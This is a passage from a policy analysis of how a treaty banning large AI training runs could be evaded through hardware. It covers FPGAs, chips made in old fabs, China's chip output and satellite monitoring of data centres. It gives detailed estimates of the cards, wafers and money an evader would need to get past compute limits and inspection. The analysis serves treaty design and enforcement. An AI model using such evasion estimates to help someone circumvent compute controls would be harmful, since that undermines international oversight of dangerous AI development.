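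Multipliers built from logic tables take up a lot of room, so FPGAs also contain ready-made arithmetic blocks. In *Cruella*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AMD card whose blocks each compute (A + D) × B + C. The V80 has 10,848 blocks of a newer type and about 84 MB of on-chip memory, compared with the 50 MB of shared cache that Nvidia lists for the H100.

A configuration file fills in the logic tables, sets the mode of each arithmetic block and opens or closes the switches between the wires. Most FPGAs lose this configuration when the power goes off and load the file again at the next start. Loading a different file produces a different circuit. This flexibility makes the chip slower, because signals pass through the switches. Yang and colleagues ran their design at 185 million ticks per second, about a tenth of the H100's rate.

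### Why rules for fixed processors fit badly

A regulator can rate a fixed processor by the top speed its manufacturer publishes. American export rules, for example, score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. One important threshold is a score of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adopts the criteria in those rules, which also depend on how densely a chip packs its computing power and whether the seller markets it for data centres. The paper leaves a full definition of an AI chip to later work.

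An FPGA's top speed depends on its configuration file. The design by Yang and colleagues performs 4,096 multiplications per tick when one of the two numbers has 4 bits, and 1,024 when both have 16. Counting the arithmetic blocks doesn't establish the top speed either, because multipliers can also be built from logic tables. Yang and colleagues built all the multipliers this way in one variant, which took 59 percent more tables. *LUT-LLM* (2025) describes a design that looks up precomputed answers instead of calculating them, which cuts the number of arithmetic operations fourfold, so a FLOP counter would miss most of the work.

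AMD's own figures show the same problem. AMD's *Versal HBM Series Product Brief* gives up to 75 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the V80's chip family, counting only the arithmetic blocks. AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) gives a total of up to 157 trillion for the same family, presumably because it includes the logic tables. Under the export formula, these figures score 600 and 1,256, both far below the 4,800 threshold. AMD advertises the V80 for uses such as data analytics, network security and finance, so a test based on marketing could easily miss it too.

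The buyer can also add abilities that did not exist when the chip was made. Yang and colleagues configured a card from 2021 to work directly with a 4-bit number format standardised in 2023.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that imperfect thresholds can still work. After the United States tightened its definition of restricted chips in October 2023, evaders who had been buying chips just below the limit turned to smuggling, which suggests that the new definition covered the right chips. But this shows only which chips people want while they can still smuggle H100s. A ban could make FPGAs, like gaming cards, more attractive.

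A limit on memory may work better for FPGAs than a limit on speed. Forty V80s together have 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the limit in MIRI's revised rule, but only 1.5 times the 8-bit speed of one H100. If the rule covered FPGAs, the memory limit would apply to a collection of these cards long before the speed limit did.

### Signed configuration files

Many high-end FPGAs can already reject configuration files that lack an approved signature. A company that builds FPGAs into its products can burn a fingerprint of its public key into tiny fuses on each chip, which then loads only files signed with the matching private key. This stops a thief or saboteur from changing the product, but the company that owns the key can still sign any file it chooses, and that company could be the one a ban needs to restrain.

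Under a ban, somebody else would have to hold the key. The manufacturer could burn in a regulator's key before selling the chip. Many existing chips still have blank fuses, so inspectors could also burn the key into cards already in use, if they could find them. No update can add a secret key to an old processor that lacks one.

The regulator would then have to decide which files to sign. A signature proves that somebody approved a file, but not what circuit the file creates. Reviewers would need the original design, and even then they might not be able to tell whether the circuit was meant for AI, because radar and mobile networks also need large arrays of multipliers. An approved file could even contain a simple general-purpose processor, which would run any software the owner gave it later.

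Reviewing every file would also be slow, since engineers may test several versions in a day. Amazon has a partial solution for the FPGAs it rents out. Customers submit their designs, and Amazon checks them and produces the file that the chip loads. But Amazon designed these checks to protect its hardware, not to detect forbidden AI training, and the system depends on Amazon owning the machines.

Several governments could share the keys, as with expiring licences, but this is untried. Ansari finds that nobody has built a prototype of a system for approving training runs this way. For both training runs and configuration files, it is unclear who would choose the signatories, how they would manage the keys and what would happen if one failed to respond.

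Armed forces would be especially reluctant. According to the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, the F-35 fighter and the Javelin missile both depend on FPGAs. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to submit its missile guidance circuits to an international body for approval.

Old chips would remain a problem for a long time. The Atlantic Council reports that a single FPGA model often stays in production for 5 to 25 years, and owners can reprogram an old chip for a new use. In 2020, German researchers showed how to defeat the encryption and authentication of configuration files on an older, widely used family of Xilinx chips. The flaw is in the silicon, so no update can repair it.

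### How many FPGAs equal 16 H100s?

The table compares the V80 with the H100. The speed given for the V80 is the maximum for its chip family, but AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) lists no chip in that family with more arithmetic blocks. Farnell, an electronics distributor, lists the V80 card's power. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. The dense figure, which excludes skipped operations, is half as large.

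| | Alveo V80 | H100 | H100's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 75 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 26 |
| Memory bandwidth | 820 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 2.5 |
| Power | 190 W | 700 W | 3.7 |
| Price | $9,495 | $25,000–30,000 | about 3 |

The FPGA is closest to the H100 on memory and furthest behind on arithmetic, so the number of FPGA cards needed to match 16 H100s depends on the job.

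| What the cards must match | V80s needed | List price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 40 | $380,000 | 8 kW |
| Memory bandwidth | 66 | $630,000 | 13 kW |
| 8-bit speed | 423 | $4.0 million | 80 kW |
| 16-bit speed, used in most training | 905 | $8.6 million | 172 kW |

The last row uses AMD's figure of 17.5 trillion floating-point operations per second, though a clever 16-bit design might do better. If the logic tables also contributed and the card reached 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 200 cards would be enough for the third row. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 and use 11 kW, so nobody would choose FPGAs for training unless they couldn't get better hardware.

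Some chips sold alongside FPGAs are much faster than FPGAs because they contain fixed AI processors. AMD Xilinx's *Versal AI Core Product Selection Guide* (2022) lists one whose fixed processors perform up to 202 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 9 trillion for its arithmetic blocks. AMD listed the V70, a discontinued card of this kind, at 404 trillion, about a fifth of an H100's speed. A rule could treat these fixed processors like any other AI chip, since the owner cannot rewire them.

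### How much computing power do all FPGAs have?

The Atlantic Council puts annual FPGA sales at roughly $10 billion, which is about 1.4 percent of the chip industry. If buyers spent all of that on V80s at the list price, the calculation would be:

- $10 billion ÷ $9,495 = 1.05 million cards
- 1.05 million × 75 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion = about 40,000 H100-equivalents a year

The true figure could be three times higher, because large customers pay much less than the list price. It could also be several times lower, because many FPGAs are small chips with little computing power. A range of 10,000 to 120,000 seems reasonable. By comparison, the projected stock of AI chips grew by about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

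Ten years of FPGA sales at the central rate would add up to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 percent of the AI chips in the world today. This is probably an overestimate, because older FPGAs are slower. Most FPGAs also sit inside cars, phone masts and weapons, where they have no fast memory and would be hard to link together.

If large accelerator cards, the ones that matter for training, make up a tenth of sales, the industry sells the equivalent of about 100,000 V80s a year. A buyer who got all of them and used 40 percent of their floating-point speed could perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in a year, 20 times the limit in the MIRI draft. But nobody could quietly buy $1 billion worth of cards from a handful of manufacturers. A purchase of a few hundred would be easier to hide, and 905 V80s would match 16 H100s.

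### Running language models on FPGAs

Engineers have successfully run finished models on FPGAs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DFX, which ran GPT-2 on four cards at about 120 tokens per second. A later system, FlightLLM, ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. On a newer FPGA, it was 1.2 times as fast as an Nvidia A100 when serving one user at a time. On the V80, *LUT-LLM* ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model 1.1 to 3.3 times faster than the graphics processors tested against it, and used much less energy.

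In tests by Yang and colleagues, an Nvidia A40 GPU from 2020 generated text faster than their FPGA card and used between 0.92 and 2.01 times as much energy per token.

FPGAs do well at generating text for one user because this task depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Yang and colleagues left most of their card's arithmetic blocks unused because the memory could not have supplied them with data fast enough.

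Fast arithmetic does help a great deal with reading a prompt, because a graphics processor can work on all the words at once. *HyCoInfer* (2026) notes that FlightLLM took nearly 30 times as long as an A100 to produce its first token, though it then generated text at about the same speed.

*SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports that an FPGA was faster than a gaming card, the RTX 5090, on a short prompt but slower on a longer one. With a 32-token prompt, the FPGA produced 518 tokens per second over the whole request, compared with 407 for the gaming card. With a 256-token prompt, the FPGA produced 187 and the gaming card 404. The gaming card was using 32-bit numbers, which are far from its fastest setting.

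Prompt reading is a better guide to training than text generation is, because training also processes many tokens at once. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, and a V80's rated 8-bit speed is about three times that of FlightLLM's card. These differences roughly cancel, so if the 30-fold gap applied to training, matching 16 H100s would take roughly 500 V80s. That is close to the 423 in the table, although the agreement may be partly luck.

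### Training on FPGAs

Training experiments on FPGAs are still tiny. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) describes what it calls the first FPGA system for training transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. The models took up 36.7 to 93.5 MB before compression, so the largest had about 23 million parameters, and they learned to interpret questions about air travel. The system compressed each model so that its parameters and the corrections made to them during training fitted in the chip's own memory. Training used as little as a quarter of the energy of similar training on a gaming graphics card.

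*NeuronFabric* (2026) proposes an even smaller model, with 334,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. So far it has run only as ordinary software. At full precision, the parameters and the records needed to update them would fill the intended FPGA's 4 MB of main on-chip memory, leaving no room for working data.

DeepSeek-V3 has about 29,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. To train a similar model, an evader would have to split it across more than 300 V80s just to store it, then design the circuits and the network to connect them. This is physically possible, and AI systems that write code might make the engineering much easier. But an organisation able to do it could probably obtain gaming cards, which already have well-tested training software.

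### Designing a chip is easier than making one

Nvidia designs its chips and pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. A design is a set of files that people can copy and share. Manufacturing the chips takes hundreds of steps, all of which have to work, in a factory with extremely clean rooms and hundreds of specialised machines.

Open design kits have made chip design accessible to amateurs. A design kit describes what a particular fab can build, including the size of each component and the minimum distance between wires. Fabs used to share their kits only under secrecy agreements. In 2020, Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater published one for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, a generation that was new around 2001. Anyone can now design a chip for that process with free software.

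Shared production runs make manufacturing affordable by putting many customers' designs on the same wafer, the disc of silicon from which a fab cuts chips. Through Tiny Tapeout, a hobbyist can pay a few hundred dollars for a tile with room for about 1,000 simple logic gates. That is roughly enough for one circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a total. An H100 does the work of millions of these circuits.

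Universities also design AI chips and have commercial fabs make them. MIT's Eyeriss, from 2016, has 168 arithmetic units and runs at 200 million clock cycles per second. About 15,000 Eyeriss chips would match the 16-bit speed of one H100.

### What people have made themselves

The chips people have made without a commercial fab are far simpler. In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American student working in a garage, made a chip with 100 transistors. Its features were about 10 micrometres across, similar to those of Intel's first processor in 1971. Students at Carnegie Mellon University run a project called Hacker Fab, which publishes plans so that others can build cheap chipmaking tools.

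University laboratories have better equipment but mostly use it to study new materials. In 2019, researchers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built one from about 5,900 transistors made of a material only three atoms thick. Both processors have far fewer transistors than an H100 AI chip, which has 80 billion.

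Some laboratories can draw lines as fine as those on a modern chip by using a beam of electrons, but they cannot draw enough of them. Suppose the beam must cover half of an area the size of an H100, 8.14 square centimetres, and the light-sensitive coating needs 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre. With a fairly strong beam of 10 nanoamperes, each layer takes:

- 8.14 × 0.5 × 100 = 407 microcoulombs
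- 407 microcoulombs ÷ 10 nanoamperes = 40,700 seconds, or about 11 hours

A chip with 40 such layers would need 19 days of continuous drawing, and one mistake could ruin it. The finest lines would take far longer because they need a weaker beam. Commercial fabs avoid this slow drawing by projecting a whole pattern onto the wafer at once.

### Matching an H100 with 130-nanometre chips

Nvidia's top graphics card of 2004, the GeForce 6800 Ultra, is a good starting point for estimating what an older fab could do. IBM made its chip on a 130-nanometre process. It had 222 million transistors on 287 square millimetres, ran at 400 million ticks per second and used about 80 watts. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres and runs at about 1,830 million ticks. Copying it transistor for transistor, and making up for the slower clock with more chips, would require:

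- 222 million ÷ 287 = 0.77 million transistors per square millimetre
- 80 billion ÷ 0.77 million = about 103,000 square millimetres
- 103,000 × (1,830 ÷ 400) = about 470,000 square millimetres
- 470,000 ÷ 287 = about 1,650 chips

A wafer 200 millimetres across has room for about 83 chips of this size, so replacing one H100 would take 20 wafers if every chip worked. Together, the chips would use about 130 kW, nearly 190 times as much as the H100.

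But an evader has no need to copy the whole H100, much of which does nothing for 8-bit arithmetic. The smallest possible design would contain little more than multipliers. SkyWater's densest open library fits 266,000 simple gates per square millimetre, or about 186,000 when 30 percent of the area is left for wiring. At 1,000 gates per circuit and 200 million ticks per second:

- 1,979 trillion operations = 990 trillion multiplications, each with an addition
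- 990 trillion ÷ 200 million = 4.95 million circuits
- 4.95 million × 1,000 ÷ 186,000 = about 27,000 square millimetres

Another 2,000 square millimetres would provide 50 MB of on-chip memory. The total is 100 chips of the same size as before, or just over one wafer.

This version's electricity estimate starts from figures Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published in 2014. On a 45-nanometre process, an 8-bit multiplication and a 32-bit addition together take about 0.3 trillionths of a joule. At 130 nanometres, larger transistors and a higher voltage raise this about 12-fold, to 3.5 trillionths. Doubling that to cover storage and the clock gives 7 trillionths, which comes to about 7 kW for the whole machine, ten times as much as an H100 uses.

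Enough 130-nanometre chips working together could match the memory speed of an H100. Such chips could not realistically use high-bandwidth memory, but the GeForce card read its ordinary graphics memory at 35 GB per second. At that speed, a hundred chips, each with its own memory, would read 3,500 GB per second in total, slightly more than an H100. They would still have to exchange data with each other, which a single H100 does internally.

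| | Minimal design | Full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per H100 | 100 | 1,650 |
| Wafers per H100 | 1.2 | 20 |
| Power per H100 | 7 kW | 130 kW |
| Wafers for 16 H100s | 19 | 320 |
| Power for 16 H100s | 110 kW | 2.1 MW |

A real machine would probably be closer to the full copy. In Google's first AI chip, the main array of multipliers took up only about a quarter of the area, because the chip also had to store and move data. Training also usually needs floating-point numbers, and circuits for those are several times larger than circuits for 8-bit integers.

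### Who could get the wafers?

Even 320 wafers is a small order for a commercial fab. A plant that finishes 10,000 wafers a month makes that many in a day. At $2,000 each, they would cost $640,000, not much more than 16 H100s. Designing the chip and connecting 26,000 of them would be much harder than getting the wafers made. Running them for two years would take about 37 gigawatt-hours, or $3.7 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company could afford that, and a country with its own old fabs could do it without anyone else's cooperation. So a fab isn't necessarily harmless just because its transistors are slow and outdated.

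Shared production runs are a much less practical source. Efabless, which organised many of them before it closed in 2025, initially charged about $10,000 for 100 chips, each with 10 square millimetres for the customer's design. Even the minimal design would need 29 of these orders to match one H100, costing $290,000. The organisers also receive every design before production, so they would have a good chance of noticing someone who kept ordering thousands of identical multipliers.

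Small fabs could eventually remove the need for a large manufacturer's help. Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi to build small fabs that can produce chips quickly. In Japan, the Minimal Fab project has developed cabinet-sized machines that process wafers half an inch across. Each wafer has an area of about 120 square millimetres, so even if the machines achieved 130-nanometre quality, matching one H100 would take about 240 wafers for the minimal design and nearly 4,000 for the full copy. Such fabs suit prototypes and small batches. They would seriously concern those enforcing a ban if somebody made them both precise and fast, or built thousands of them. Controls on chipmaking tools would then have to cover them.

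### Unusual designs

Some newer AI chips don't use high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. Groq's first chip keeps all its data in 230 MB of fast on-chip memory, and GlobalFoundries made it on a 14-nanometre process that is far from the most advanced. The drawback is that a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, would need more than 300 of these chips. At 130 nanometres, where a bit of this memory takes up about 2.4 square micrometres, storing the same model would take over 40 wafers. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, which would raise the total to almost 700 wafers.

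Chips like Groq's would also escape MIRI's memory limit, because it counts only high-bandwidth memory and they have none. The separate limit on computing power would still apply. Each Groq chip can perform 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so about 42 of them match the computing power of 16 H100s.

Another approach is to build a finished model into the circuits. The start-up Taalas did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and reported about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Permanent storage is much more compact than rewritable memory. If a permanent bit took half a square micrometre on a 130-nanometre process, DeepSeek-V3 compressed to four bits per parameter would fit on about 43 wafers. But each chip would hold a different part of the model, so the fab would need more than a thousand different masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern.

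Such a chip can't train a new model, because its parameters never change. It could make an existing dangerous model cheaper and faster to run, and nobody could later update the chip to add restrictions. Unlike an FPGA, though, it can't be reprogrammed, so inspectors could in principle open one chip from a batch and establish what all the others do.

Analogue chips are the best fit for old fabs. The start-up Mythic makes one that stores parameters as electrical charge in flash memory, the kind used in memory sticks, and multiplies by passing currents through the memory cells. The chip is made on a 40-nanometre process and performs about 25 trillion operations per second on roughly 4 watts. On paper, 80 of them match the 8-bit speed of an H100 with less than half the electricity, although analogue results are less precise.

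This weakens the case that old fabs carry a heavy penalty for running small models, but it does much less to weaken the case for training. Flash memory typically wears out after 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites, and training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps, each of which changed the parameters. A developer could keep the changing parameters in ordinary memory and rewrite the flash only occasionally, but the chip would then lose most of the advantage of doing calculations in the same place the data is stored.

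## What if a country outside the agreement makes its own chips?

A country with its own chip industry can leave attestation out of the chips it makes. China is the best guide to how many chips such a country could produce, because the United States and its allies have spent years restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Huawei should still make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, but in a year those chips could perform 11,000 times as much computation as the MIRI draft's threshold for prohibiting training. If China joined a ban, no country outside it could make modern AI chips for perhaps a decade, although a few could make large numbers of worse ones much sooner.

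### What a state needs

To make an AI chip, engineers use specialised software to turn a design into manufacturing instructions. A chip factory then uses light to print the circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Packaging then joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory through thousands of tiny wires. Finally, developers need software to use the chip efficiently.

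The table lists the leading companies at each step and China's substitutes, drawing mainly on a September 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI.

| Step | Leading companies | China's substitute | How good is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon and others | Huawei's best chip has half the 8-bit speed of an H100 |
| Lithography | ASML | Older machines, mostly ASML's too | Good enough for 7-nanometre chips, at a high cost |
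| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC, with Hua Hong starting | Half the transistor density of TSMC, and more defects |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | Scarce and two generations behind |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Strong |
| Software | Nvidia | Huawei's CANN | Years behind |

Software problems make it harder to train models on Chinese chips, but they don't prevent it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan now says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible.

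### How much China makes

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips differ mainly in where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use slower, ordinary memory that Chinese companies can supply.
- 430,000 are older chips with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

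Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out this year. The chips with Chinese memory show what China could make without foreign stacks. There are 990,000 of these chips, each worth about half an H100, for a total of roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. The last column of the next table shows what one year's chips could compute in a year at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed.

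| Huawei's output | H100-equivalents a year | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 120,000 | 1.5×10^27 |
| 2026, all Chinese memory | 500,000 | 6.2×10^27 |
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 1.1×10^28 |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 1 million | 1.2×10^28 |
| 2030, optimistic | 12–18 million | 1.5–2.2×10^29 |

Huawei's total output might therefore grow little between 2026 and 2028, and then very fast. The 2030 figure assumes that China makes 2 million wafers of memory a month and uses 30 percent of them for high-bandwidth memory, which would be difficult for companies that made almost no high-bandwidth memory in 2025. CXMT, the largest of them, seems to be expanding quickly. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue rose 613 percent in a year, but a shortage had pushed up memory prices,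 so its output grew much less than its revenue.

*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has also brought its next chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. A faster chip would get more computation out of the same scarce memory.

### Defects

A single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Large dies are more likely to contain one, so the yield, or share of dies that work, falls exponentially with area:

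yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area)

Epoch illustrates this with Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processor. If 70 percent of these processors work, as Epoch assumes, there are 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same rate, only 18 percent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip would work, compared with 35 percent of the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor. This is probably why Huawei made the successor's dies smaller.

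Real yields may be lower. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent for Ascend chips and 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026), TechInsights judged SMIC's newest process unsuitable for large AI chips because of low yields. If Epoch is right that Huawei is using that process for most of this year's chips, either the smaller dies must have improved yields or Huawei is willing to discard many defective chips.

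Analysts disagree about whether memory or fab capacity limits China's chipmaking more. Epoch thinks it is memory, while *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) emphasises the fabs. A rough calculation helps to reconcile the two views. Huawei's new chips each contain two dies, so making 1.07 million chips takes 2.14 million working dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies.

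- At a 35 percent yield: 2.14 million ÷ 49 = about 44,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month
- At a 12.5 percent yield: 2.14 million ÷ 17.5 = about 122,000 wafers, or 10,000 a month

SMIC's advanced capacity was due to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, according to projections in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. If so, Huawei has plenty of wafers even at the lower yield. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a *Nikkei* report that all of China makes fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month. In that case, Huawei's AI chips could use more than half of them, leaving little for phones and for other AI chip designers.

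China is building more chip factories. *Nikkei*'s sources gave a target of 100,000 wafers within one to two years, and some of them mentioned another 500,000 by 2030.

### Progress on lithography

SMIC has no EUV machines. It uses the previous type, deep ultraviolet (DUV), and exposes the same layer several times to build up finer patterns. Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* reports that SMIC's newest process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than a TSMC process that uses EUV. But every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a defect, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips is twice as dense.

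*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes reports that Huawei was testing its own EUV prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with it in 2026. SMIC's best process in mass production still relies on DUV, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference until after 2030. Huawei plans to make up for the lack of EUV by stacking two layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

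China's dependence on imported DUV machines gives other countries some leverage. IFP recommends that the United States and its allies stop selling the most capable ones to China. Countries in the agreement could also withhold spare parts and repairs, which would gradually reduce the output of fabs that already have the machines.

### The Horinger data centre

Outsiders can learn a good deal from satellite photographs about where China's chips end up. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch. They identified the cooling equipment on each building and calculated how much heat it could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. One group of buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four others could support 286 megawatts of computers,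 and three of those were already running. In some photographs, the cooling fans had left coloured ghost images, a sign that they were turning.

The photographs can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye estimated that from Huawei's sales, assuming chips start running four months after they are sold. By their estimate, Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of an older model, which together equal 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000, so an inspector relying on this method could easily miss tens of thousands of chips.

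Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 40 percent utilisation, it could still reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in nine hours and the loosest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in about a year.

Workers began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger site in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data page updated in November. Foreign governments would have had 20 months to notice a project built in the open like this one. A fourth building should bring the site's computing power to the equivalent of 104,000 H100 chips by the end of December.

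Horinger is one of the largest Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye found, and they name only two that probably match or slightly exceed it. The AI developer Z.ai may have a bigger one. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the company has built a site with more than three times Horinger's power, using only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it.

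### If China joins

If China joined the agreement, inspectors could visit its fabs, and the remaining worry would be some other country. The most capable candidates are South Korea and Taiwan, which already have a large part of the industry. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung also has advanced fabs for processors. Taiwan has TSMC. Both countries would still need ASML to keep their machines running, but either could cause serious trouble by staying out, so a ban would need both to join.

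Any other country would have to start from much further back. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that copying the supply chain would probably take even a technologically advanced country more than a decade. China's experience supports this. It began with a large electronics industry and many imported machines, yet its best AI chips are still three to four years behind Nvidia's. An attempt would also be hard to hide from the few companies that sell the necessary equipment.

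But breaking a ban doesn't require state-of-the-art chips. Fabs in Germany, Japan and Singapore, among other places, can make 28-nanometre chips, a generation from around 2011. Nvidia's best graphics card of that generation, the Titan X of 2015, had 8 billion transistors, ran at 1,075 million ticks per second and used 250 watts. The same full-copy calculation as for 130-nanometre chips gives:

- (80 billion ÷ 8 billion) × (1,830 ÷ 1,075) = 17 chips per H100
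- 17 × 250 watts = about 4.3 kilowatts, six times as much as an H100

About 90 of these chips fit on a wafer. If half of them worked, a fab that processed 10,000 wafers a month could make more than 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, over a third of Huawei's output. This is a theoretical maximum. Designing the chip and getting it into production would probably take two or three years, and running a year's output would take about 1.4 gigawatts of electricity. The chips would also need ordinary memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that too. But a country that took control of a tenth of such a fab's capacity for a month would get far more than the 80 H100-equivalents that can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. So the decade-long estimate applies to competing with the leading AI companies, not to passing the limit in the MIRI draft.

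### If China stays outside

If China stayed outside the agreement, the gap would be a national programme, and no rule about devices would affect it. China would have this year's chip output, its chips from earlier years and smuggled chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s. It could keep adding to this stock even if it then had to rely on memory made in China.

A country making its own chips outside the agreement is more dangerous than comparisons with Nvidia suggest. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips. If Huawei put all the chips it made in 2026 at one site, that site would have nearly 80 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Huawei's software would waste some of that, but a ban would have stopped everyone else from moving ahead.

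China could also supply chips to other countries that refused to join, but for now it has few to spare. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put its export plans on hold. China could have more chips to spare if production reached Epoch's optimistic figure for 2030.

### Can a ban work without every country?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the draft treaty, accepts that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint, but argues that a coalition could succeed without universal membership if it controls chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines for making them, and the chips that outsiders already have would gradually wear out. Members would keep their own chips in monitored data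 centres, so nobody abroad could rent them for forbidden training. They would also ban their citizens from helping with such training anywhere.

The coalition would reward countries for joining, for example by letting them use its computers for safe purposes, and restrict trade with those that refused. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters.

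This plan depends heavily on who joins. The team calls the United States and China necessary members, and considers it virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if both countries and their close allies take part. Much of the argument fails without China, which already has fabs, chips and researchers. Refusing to supply China would only slow it down, and destroying its data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

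The precedents it cites are not very encouraging either. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The world survived that, but the team thinks a single superintelligence could kill everyone. The case for an incomplete coalition is therefore much stronger when the countries outside it would need ten years to build a chip industry than when one of them already has the chips.

The team also concedes that outsiders could keep improving their algorithms until they needed only a small number of chips. It expects this to take many years for a country with little computing power.

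### Do restrictions speed up substitutes?

A common objection is that cutting off a country's chip supply pushes it to build its own industry faster. There is plenty of evidence that China's industry is growing under export controls. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). China has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres with 80 percent domestic chips (James, 2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

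The growth of China's chip industry under American controls doesn't prove that the controls caused it. In *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), industry observers told the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that the shift to domestic chips was irreversible whether the controls tightened or relaxed. If that's true, tightening them would give China little extra motivation to make its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to China's progress, but notes that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom.

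IFP makes a more convincing argument about supply. Huawei already has more customers than it can serve, so losing Nvidia as a competitor doesn't allow it to make more chips. It lacks memory and good lithography, which the export controls withhold. The Chinese government can also create demand by telling companies to buy domestic chips, and it has discouraged them from buying some of Nvidia's chips.

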